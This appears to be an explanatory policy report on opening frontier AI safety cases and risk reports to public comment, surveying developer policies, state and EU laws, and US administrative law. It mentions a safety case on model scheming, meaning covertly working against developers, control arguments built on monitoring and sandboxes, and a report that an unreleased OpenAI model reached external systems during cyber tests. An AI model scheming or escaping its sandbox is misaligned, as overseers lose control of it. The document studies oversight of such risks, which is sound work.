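# Should Frontier AI Safety Cases and Risk Reports Be Opened to Public Comment?

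## What are safety cases and risk reports, and what would public comment on them involve?

A safety case is a document in which a developer uses evidence to argue, step by step, that its system is safe enough for a particular purpose and setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and other machinery whose failure can kill many people. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some developers also publish risk reports, which collect the evidence for and against serious risk from their systems but don't have to conclude that the systems are safe.

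In both safety cases and risk reports, a company assesses its own product, and most of the people a mistake would harm have no part in the assessment. Public comment is one way to include them. The best-known form is the US notice-and-comment process, in which a government agency publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone, and responds to the significant ones when it makes its decision. A similar process for AI is hard to discuss clearly because several kinds of document have similar names and "opening" a document can mean several things.

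### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objective is the claim the developer has to establish. The paper's example is that a system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The scope sets the conditions under which the claim holds. The evidence includes test results and expert reports, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the objective. The developer bears the burden of proof because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

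Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model "cannot give meaningful help with a cyberattack". That claim is too vague to test, so the developer limits it to one version of the model, used with any software that customers can connect to it today, for the next six months. The developer defines "meaningful help" as letting a person with basic programming skills get further into a protected network than they would with a search engine.

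The argument might then follow a pattern that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call an inability argument. A red team (experts who play the attacker) lists the ways the model could help an intruder, such as by finding a flaw in a program or writing the code that exploits it. For each one, the team designs a proxy task, chosen so that a model that fails it could not do the real task. The developer trains the model on examples of the proxy tasks, so that it doesn't fail only for lack of practice, and then tests it. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it could not help with the attack either. The evidence would be the red team's list, the training records and the test scores, such as 2 tasks solved out of 60.

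A defeater is a specific reason to doubt one of these steps. An outside reader might notice that the testers let the model try each task once, while an attacker could let it try a thousand times, which weakens the evidence. Another reader might notice that the red team overlooked phishing, which means writing deceptive messages that trick staff into giving up their passwords. The conclusion would then not follow even if every score were accurate. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so the developer also has to argue that its team is about as inventive as the attackers it imitates.

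Each objection shows that the developer has not yet made its case, but not that the model is dangerous. The developer can reply with more tests, a better argument or a narrower claim.

Developers and researchers sometimes skip the argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published framework in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. A commenter can check a score of 2 out of 60, but can't challenge the reasons for considering it low enough if nobody has written them down.

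### Where safety cases come from

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues write that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following specific rules of product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. In the standard example, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, and after Lord Cullen's public inquiry Britain required operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases. The method has since spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars.

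Safety cases are popular, but their effectiveness is not well established. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics blame them for a false sense of assurance.

Clymer and colleagues published one of the first detailed proposals for AI in March 2024. Besides inability, they described three other kinds of argument. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm but claims that monitoring and restrictions would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not do harm even if it could. In a deference argument, credible AI advisers vouch for the safety of other AI systems. They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) fits that expectation so far, since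 its argument is mostly about control. The company, which makes ChatGPT, writes that during research it relies heavily on security and on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) because it cannot yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm.

The 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues already gave outsiders a role. Independent experts would write a "risk case" against the system, so that evaluators would hear both sides. This risk case is different from a developer's own risk report. As a partial model, Clymer and colleagues pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, whose meetings are often open to the public. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it.

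Companies have adopted safety cases gradually. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024. In late September 2026, OpenAI still described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in training guidelines covered by The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, it listed them among the processes it had introduced.

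Feakins and colleagues think the AI version of the safety case has lost part of the engineering concept. In engineering, developers start the safety case with the first design decisions and keep using it until the system is retired, whereas researchers writing about AI have mostly described a justification that the developer produces once the model exists. Public comment on such a justification can still affect whether and how a company releases a model, but it arrives too late to affect how the company trained it.

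### Five documents with similar names

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it and a company first piloted such a policy. METR counted twelve such policies when it wrote the paper. A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. Showing that a system complies with the framework is not enough to make a safety case. Buhl and colleagues explain that the developer also has to justify the framework by showing why a model below its thresholds is safe enough.

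Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives the clearest specification of a risk report. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering all of its publicly deployed models and certain internal ones. Each report describes how the models might cause catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and behaviour, the protections in place and the risk that remains. The company then explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk, which is a different conclusion from finding the models safe enough. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, but it could do so and still go ahead with the model.

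California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but the summaries don't have to contain anything like a full argument for safety.

A safety determination, finally, is a regulator's decision that a particular system may or may not go into use. The term has also been used more loosely for companies' judgements about their own products. Clymer and colleagues quote a California bill of early 2024 under which developers would have made a "positive safety determination", and OpenAI writes of its own "determinations", which internal bodies may review. Who makes the determination matters once somebody has to answer comments.

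| Document | Author | Subject | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Developer | Its policy for all its frontier models | Standing, with periodic revision |
| Safety case | Developer | Why one system is safe enough in one setting | Before a major decision such as release; in engineering, from design to retirement |
| Risk report | Developer | The evidence about risk across its current models | At Anthropic, every three to six months, not at each release |
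| Transparency report | Developer, under a legal duty | Basic facts about a new model and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments | At or before release |
| Safety determination | Regulator | Whether a particular system may go into use | Before the use that it allows or forbids |

### Notice and comment in three steps

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies act, sets out the procedure for making rules. The Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (2012) describes this procedure.

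The agency first gives notice, normally in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must state the agency's legal authority and include either the text of the proposed rule or a description of the subjects and issues involved. This lets people see what they are commenting on before the agency decides.

Next, anyone may send in written "data, views, or arguments". The Act sets no minimum comment period. A 1993 presidential order recommends at least 60 days in most cases, though not for independent agencies. Courts ask more generally whether the opportunity to comment was adequate.

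In the last step, the agency considers the relevant material and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Act requires only a "concise general" statement. In practice, agencies write long preambles that respond to commenters' questions, and courts expect them to answer the significant points. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

Commenters have no vote, so an agency can read a thousand objections, explain why it disagrees and issue the rule unchanged. Only the "direct final" rule, which agencies use for routine matters, gives commenters something close to a veto. If the agency receives even one adverse comment, it withdraws the rule and starts again with ordinary notice and comment. Otherwise, the rule takes effect on a set date.

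All of this concerns rules. A decision about one company's model would more likely count as an adjudication, and US law on public comment is different for adjudications.

### Four degrees of openness

Notice and comment bundles together four things that an AI developer or regulator could do separately.

The least demanding option is for a developer to publish the document on its website, perhaps with passages removed. Google DeepMind did this with a safety case arguing that its models were incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against their developers. Publication let independent researchers examine the argument, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) records, but left the company free to ignore them.

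Accepting comments goes a little further. OpenAI invited "feedback from the community" on its September training guidelines. California law requires transparency reports to include a way for people to contact the developer. An email address would presumably be enough, and the law does not require the developer to reply.

A duty to answer requires the developer to sort the comments, decide which are significant and explain its reasons in writing, where others can judge them. In the invented cyberattack case, the developer would have to run the missing phishing test or explain why the omission does not matter. Anthropic's policy on external review does not impose this duty. The company selects reviewers, which it has firmly committed to do in some circumstances, and asks them to publish their views within 30 days of receiving a risk report. It expects to spend some time on their follow-up questions,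 but it does not promise a public reply, and only the selected reviewers are invited.

The most demanding option is to postpone the release, or the regulatory decision, until the comments have been received and answered. Anthropic sends its report to the company's board after the chief executive approves it, and reviewers get it within a week of its going to the board. Many of the models in the report are already on sale by then, so the reviewers' criticism can influence later decisions more easily than the one under review.

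A developer could answer public comments without delaying a model's release, for example by releasing it on Monday and responding over the following two months. A legislature could also impose a delay without any comment process. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop more advanced ones. A pause of that length would leave time for a comment period but would not by itself create one.

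### Whose document, and whose answer

The public could comment on a developer's document or on a regulator's proposed decision, and these are different procedures even if both concern the same model. In the first, a company publishes its safety case or risk report and replies to the comments. It is defending its own work, and unless a law says otherwise, nobody can compel it to reconsider. In the second, a regulator publishes a proposed decision, with the developer's safety case among the supporting material, and the regulator replies. A commenter could then argue that the safety case is sound but the regulator's standard is too lax, or that the standard is right but the developer has not met it. A court might also review the regulator's decision.

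At present, Californian law could easily accommodate only the first kind, because Senate Bill 53 doesn't require approval before release. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety, and much narrower than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. At the federal level, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported on 30 November that legislation had largely stalled, though the coming change of control in Congress might revive it. The outline from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, includes independent safety testing and government power to block models that don't satisfy the authorities. If Congress enacted that, the government would make safety determinations that could be opened to comment.

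People also disagree about which document would gain most from comment, but the general question is which of the four degrees to require. Should the developers of frontier models, or a regulator that judges them, have to take comments on safety cases and risk reports from anyone, answer the significant ones in writing, and delay a release or a decision until they have?

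## What do developers already have to publish, and must they answer comments?

As of late 2026, frontier AI developers have to publish a fair amount about safety, but neither the leading companies' policies nor the laws on frontier models require them to answer public comments. The laws are those of California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The rules differ in how much the public sees, how soon, and who else sees the passages a company redacts.

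### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic makes the most detailed promises. Its regular risk reports began with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to the policy's online version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had published a narrower report two weeks earlier, on the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy then required a written case about misalignment. It published the report anyway because, it said, ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

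Under the July 2026 version of the policy, each risk report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. New models can appear between reports, so Anthropic also promises to publish separate analyses of individual models. It publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those it has analysed. The 30 days start when the company makes that decision, and the model may already have been in use for some time.

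Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a report for reasons that include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company will mark each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many of the justifications will be "very high-level". At least 200 employees receive the full text.

Anthropic commits to showing outside reviewers the full text of a report, or nearly all of it, only when the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. A report counts as significantly redacted if people who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. Anthropic's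 chief executive, its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that helps choose the board) or the officer responsible for the policy decides whether a report meets that test. The trust can also request a review at any other time. For less capable models, Anthropic could therefore keep its commitment while publishing a report too heavily redacted for the public to assess, with no outside review unless the trust requested one.

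Readers have already influenced the policy, although they have no right to an answer. After version 3.0 appeared, they pointed out two unclear passages. One set a threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant either faster growth in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant faster growth in capabilities. It also clarified that it can pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic says neither edit significantly changed the substance. The version history mentions the comments that led to these edits, but it doesn't show whether other people raised more serious objections or what the company thought of them.

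All of this is voluntary. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can follow the changes but get no chance to object beforehand. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

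### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has two frameworks. The older Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for going ahead with each major release. It reserved the right to redact or summarise this material, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to Californian and European law. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the older framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

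These promises may change. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it. An unreleased OpenAI model had earlier reached external systems during internal cyber tests.

Under its September training guidelines, OpenAI wants safety cases to support decisions about whether a frontier training run should continue. It is unclear whether the company intends to publish these safety cases. Its invitation to the community concerned the guidelines, and people could comment on those without seeing a safety case written under them.

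The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels". An internal governance body decides whether the case is good enough. The company aims to inform the appropriate governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. It has published a safety case on scheming, but the framework does not require it to publish a similar document for every model.

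### What California requires

Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the text in AGORA, a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it can choose which objections the justification addresses.

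Every frontier developer has to publish the transparency report by the time it releases a model, and the report has to state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers also have to summarise their risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. The developer in the invented cyberattack case could probably comply by reporting the score of 2 out of 60 and its view that the risk was low. The summary wouldn't have to mention that the model had only one try at each task.

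California requires no transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, because its law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The office has to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request. A safety case that OpenAI wrote during a training run could therefore influence a major decision without California requiring the company to publish any of it.

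Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the removed text for five years, but the law gives outsiders no routine right to see it.

Members of the public can contact a developer through the channel in its transparency report, and anyone can report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the Office of Emergency Services. The office "shall review" incident reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public, so it does not have to examine a public report even when someone has been injured.

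### New York's and Illinois' additions

New York's law follows California's closely, often word for word. The Governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the same deadline for transparency reports, allows redactions on the same grounds, and also keeps the summaries about internal use confidential.

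New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file with this office before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not the safety of its models. The contact persons must take inquiries from the office and other government bodies. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but it must leave out the contact details, so the public has only the same general contact channel as in California.

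Illinois enacted its law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the annual independent audit the law's most significant difference from the other two. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

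The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted version, gives more detail on what the auditors see. Under that text, they get the unredacted originals of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer can make them read on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the redacted audit report, so a private auditor may see more than the officials who enforce the law.

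The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. This is narrower than checking whether a model is safe. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test its framework called for, even if those were the wrong tests. A public commenter might object to the choice of tests, but the law gives commenters no part in the audit.

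According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal channel for concerns and send monthly status updates to the employees who use it. An employee who thinks a risk assessment overlooked phishing could therefore expect to hear what the company was doing about it, but an outside researcher with the same objection could not.

### The European model reports

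Europe comes closest to requiring a full safety argument, but most of that argument goes to a regulator rather than the public. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how providers can meet those duties. Companies don't have to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way.

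A signatory writes a model report before it puts such a model on the European market. The report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins remain and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. A reader looking for defeaters would want this material, which the American summaries can omit. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. It can accept an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Companies may not redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it.

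The public may get much less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may also remove passages to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The EU consulted outsiders while drafting the code, but the code contains no invitation for them to comment on a particular model's report.

### Where the rules stand on the four degrees of openness

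The table shows whether each policy or law requires developers to publish, accept comments, answer them and wait for them. It also shows who sees more than the public does.

| Policy or law | What the public gets, and when | Who sees more | Accept comments? | Answer them? | Delay for them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy | Redacted risk report every three to six months; extra analyses of some models | At least 200 employees; outside reviewers in some cases | From chosen reviewers | No public reply promised | No |
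| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Test results and reasons for major releases, possibly redacted or summarised | Internal decision-makers | No formal process | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | No promise to publish each safety case | Internal governance body; governments may receive information about serious risks | No formal process | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Framework; transparency report at or before release | No routine access to redacted passages; the state gets confidential summaries on internal use | Contact channel | No | No |
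| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Contact channel | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Much as in California, plus a redacted audit report each year | Auditor | Contact channel | Only to employees who report concerns | No |
| EU code of practice | Summary of the model report, where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | AI Office, by the time of market release | No formal process | No | No |

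### How far these rules are precedents

Three state legislatures have decided that companies can publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments without giving up trade secrets or endangering the public, as long as they may redact parts. They also expect a company to say what kind of information it removed and why. A public comment process would need similar rules, and legislators could copy the existing ones.

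The timing requirement is a weaker precedent. A developer can meet the deadline by publishing its transparency report at the moment of release, before anyone outside the company has had a chance to comment. The "before, or concurrently with" wording allows earlier publication but gives companies no reason to do it. A comment period before release would need an earlier deadline and a fuller document than a summary.

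Commenters may still have some indirect influence through the rules against false statements. All three states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If an outside researcher shows a developer in writing that its phishing claim is wrong, and the developer repeats the claim in its next transparency report, the developer would find it harder to argue that the repeated statement was reasonable. This is an inference from the wording, and the rules would help only with errors of fact, because a developer that openly sets its threshold too high has misled nobody. The researcher also couldn't sue under the New York law, because the New York State Senate text creates no private right to do so. The attorney general would have to act, with penalties of up to $1 million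 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Legislators could also try to build on the duty to comply with a published framework, which would make a company's promise to answer comments legally binding. But a company could make that promise in its voluntary policy and leave it out of the document it publishes to satisfy the law, and it is uncertain whether a state could then enforce it. Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for a similar purpose.

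New York has the most room to go further without a new statute. Its office may make rules to implement the Act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to ask for fuller risk assessments. Requiring developers to answer public comments would need a bolder reading of the clause, since an answer to a critic is more than a report or a publication in the ordinary sense. Delaying a release until the answers were ready would go further still, and that power does not appear in the clause.

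## Would US law require public comment before a regulator approved a safety case?

US law probably would not require public comment before a regulator approved a safety case. If Congress created an AI regulator and told it to approve each frontier model before release, but wrote nothing about procedure, the regulator could review a developer's safety case in private and approve it without consulting anyone outside the company. The Administrative Procedure Act would require it to take comments on its general standards for safety cases, but not on its decision about a particular one. Congress could add that requirement in a sentence or two, as it has for some decisions about pesticides and vehicles. The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress in late 2026, does not include it.

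### Rules, licences and hearings

The Administrative Procedure Act separates rulemaking from adjudication. According to *Administrative Procedure Act*, an overview by the Administrative Conference of the United States, an agency makes a rule when it regulates future conduct through a general statement of law or policy. It adjudicates when it determines rights and liabilities by issuing an order. Section 553 of the Act requires notice and comment for most rules but does not apply to orders.

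In the invented cyberattack case, the developer let its model try each test task only once. If a regulator proposed requiring all developers to allow a thousand tries, it would be making a rule, and anyone could comment on the proposal. If it accepted one developer's argument that a single try was enough for one model, it would be adjudicating.

Calling the decision something other than a licence would not change this, because the Act defines a licence to include an agency's "approval" or any "other form of permission", and it treats licensing as adjudication. The Act's definition of a rule does cover statements of "particular applicability" as well as general ones. ACUS explains that Congress apparently added those words so that agencies could set rates and approve corporate reorganisations under the more flexible rulemaking procedures. A commenter could argue that approving a safety case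 is similar to those decisions and so counts as rulemaking, but the Act's express treatment of licences is a strong answer.

Adjudication can be formal or informal. A formal adjudication resembles a trial, usually before an administrative law judge, with evidence and cross-examination. The Act requires one only if another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Supreme Court read the matching words for rulemaking strictly, so a statute requiring only a "hearing" did not trigger trial-type procedures. Lower courts have disagreed about whether to read the words as strictly for adjudication. A formal hearing would be a poor substitute for public comment, because outsiders generally have to qualify as participants before they can present evidence, as they do in nuclear licensing.

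Every other decision about a particular party is an informal adjudication, which ACUS calls "by far the most prevalent form of governmental action". The Act requires almost no procedure for it. An agency that denies an application must promptly tell the applicant and briefly explain why. An "interested person" may also appear before the agency, but only as far as the orderly conduct of its business permits. A researcher could perhaps rely on that clause to write to the regulator about the missing phishing test. But the regulator would not have to answer the letter, or publish the safety case so that the researcher could find the omission in the first place.

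### Why courts could not order a comment period

If no law requires public comment, a court usually cannot require it merely because the decision is important. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court held that when an agency has followed the procedures Congress prescribed for rulemaking, courts may not normally demand more. The Atomic Energy Commission had made a rule on how to count the environmental effects of nuclear fuel when it licensed reactors. It held a hearing but did not allow cross-examination. A court of appeals overturned the rule because it considered the procedures inadequate, and the Supreme Court reversed.

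*Vermont Yankee* concerned a rule, but the Court applied the same reasoning to informal adjudication in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corp.* (1990). The corporation, a federal agency that insures private pensions, had ordered the steelmaker LTV to resume responsibility for several underfunded pension plans. LTV complained that it had not seen the material behind the order or had a proper chance to respond to it. A court of appeals agreed, but the Supreme Court again reversed because the Act did not require those steps in an informal adjudication.

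LTV had to pay, so if the Act did not entitle even LTV to extra procedure, an outsider who merely disagreed with a decision would have even less chance of getting it. The constitutional right to due process doesn't help much either, since it protects people whom the government deprives of life, liberty or property. A developer whose model the government has suspended might invoke it, but someone who fears that the model is dangerous usually couldn't.

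Courts can still review the decision. If a regulator approved a safety case without considering a serious written objection in its files, a judge might find the approval arbitrary. The objector would need standing to sue, which requires showing a concrete injury, and that is hard when the injury is a small added chance of a catastrophe that would affect everyone. This kind of review gives a regulator some reason to consider the objections it receives, but it is much weaker than a duty to publish the safety case and invite objections.

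### Adding comment to a single decision, and avoiding it

Congress can still require public comment, because *Vermont Yankee* limits only the courts. Federal pesticide law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to publish a notice of each application to register a pesticide with a new active ingredient or a changed pattern of use, and to allow 30 days for comment. Vehicle-safety law requires the Transportation Department to publish a manufacturer's application for a temporary exemption from safety standards and let the public comment. Both statutes require public comment on a decision about one company's product, so a similar clause for frontier models would have precedent in American law.

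An agency could also choose to write a comment procedure for safety cases into its own regulations. Courts would then generally hold the agency to those regulations, though a later administration could repeal them more easily than a statute.

The executive branch can sometimes avoid public comment even when it makes a rule. Section 553 excludes rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and the Act's provisions on formal adjudication have a similar exclusion. The government might invoke the Section 553 exclusion for a rule about models that can break into foreign computer networks. ACUS notes that a federal appeals court has said these exceptions should be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced". It also notes that agencies may take comments even when an exception applies.

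An agency may also skip notice and comment for "good cause" if it finds them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A regulator that had just discovered that a released model could help people make a biological weapon would have a good argument for issuing a rule immediately, but the argument would be weaker if the regulator had known for six months.

### The government's interventions in June and July 2026

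By the summer of 2026, the executive branch was already influencing which models companies could release, without any statute written for the purpose. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking for early access to AI models for oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The order stated that it did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

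Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company halted access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only as a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", and said the government had requested this limit. It had shared the partners' names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

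In early August, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does alone. It sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and therefore considers OpenAI's consent two weeks later voluntary in name only.

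The sequence of events makes that plausible, and Altman's statement shows that the request changed what OpenAI did. But the Center for American Progress infers OpenAI's motive from the timing, and a company might accept a short delay for other reasons, including concern about its model. The order's disclaimer is evidence against the claim, but it limits only what the order itself authorises, so Commerce could still use powers it already had. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

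The dispute matters a great deal to companies that want to challenge a restriction in court, but less for public comment. If the government was in effect granting licences, it was adjudicating informally and owed the public no comment period. If it was only making requests, it may not have made any decision subject to the Administrative Procedure Act's procedures. The export controls were probably exempt, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such measures, excludes most actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review.

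The public also had little information. It learned of the government's request about GPT-5.6 from OpenAI and Altman, and of the approval from a news report. Because the August framework was unpublished, outsiders could not compare either company's model with the standard officials were applying. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model. Those safeguards would let people criticize a decision, but mostly after the government had made it.

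### Where the public could speak under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules for frontier developers. It wouldn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so there would ordinarily be no safety determination for the public to comment on. The government would step in only through emergency orders.

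The public would have its best opportunity to comment when the Under Secretary wrote the rules. The bill puts every regulation under section 553, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". Three sets of rules, due within 180 days of enactment, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, govern licensing of the organisations that check the largest developers, and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger further duties. A researcher could propose that frameworks require developers to test a model with as many attempts as a realistic attacker would make, and the Under Secretary would have to respond if the point was significant.

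The deadline is tight, because a 60-day comment period would leave the Under Secretary about four months to draft the rules, read the comments and write the answers. The bill also requires a review of the framework rules at least once a year, and any resulting amendment would need notice and comment too. Between reviews, anyone could petition for a change under the Administrative Procedure Act.

For individual models, the bill largely follows California's rules on transparency reports, contact channels and incident reports, but the Under Secretary would take the place of the state's emergency office. Only the licensed verifiers could demand a written answer, because the largest developers would have 14 days to respond to the verifiers' recommendations.

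The bill's emergency procedure comes closest to a ruling on whether a particular model is safe enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

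The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before doing so, the Secretary would notify the developer, hear its views and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could apply for an expedited hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer would see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported it.

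The Secretary could then issue a final order with written findings and reasons. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. The developer could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

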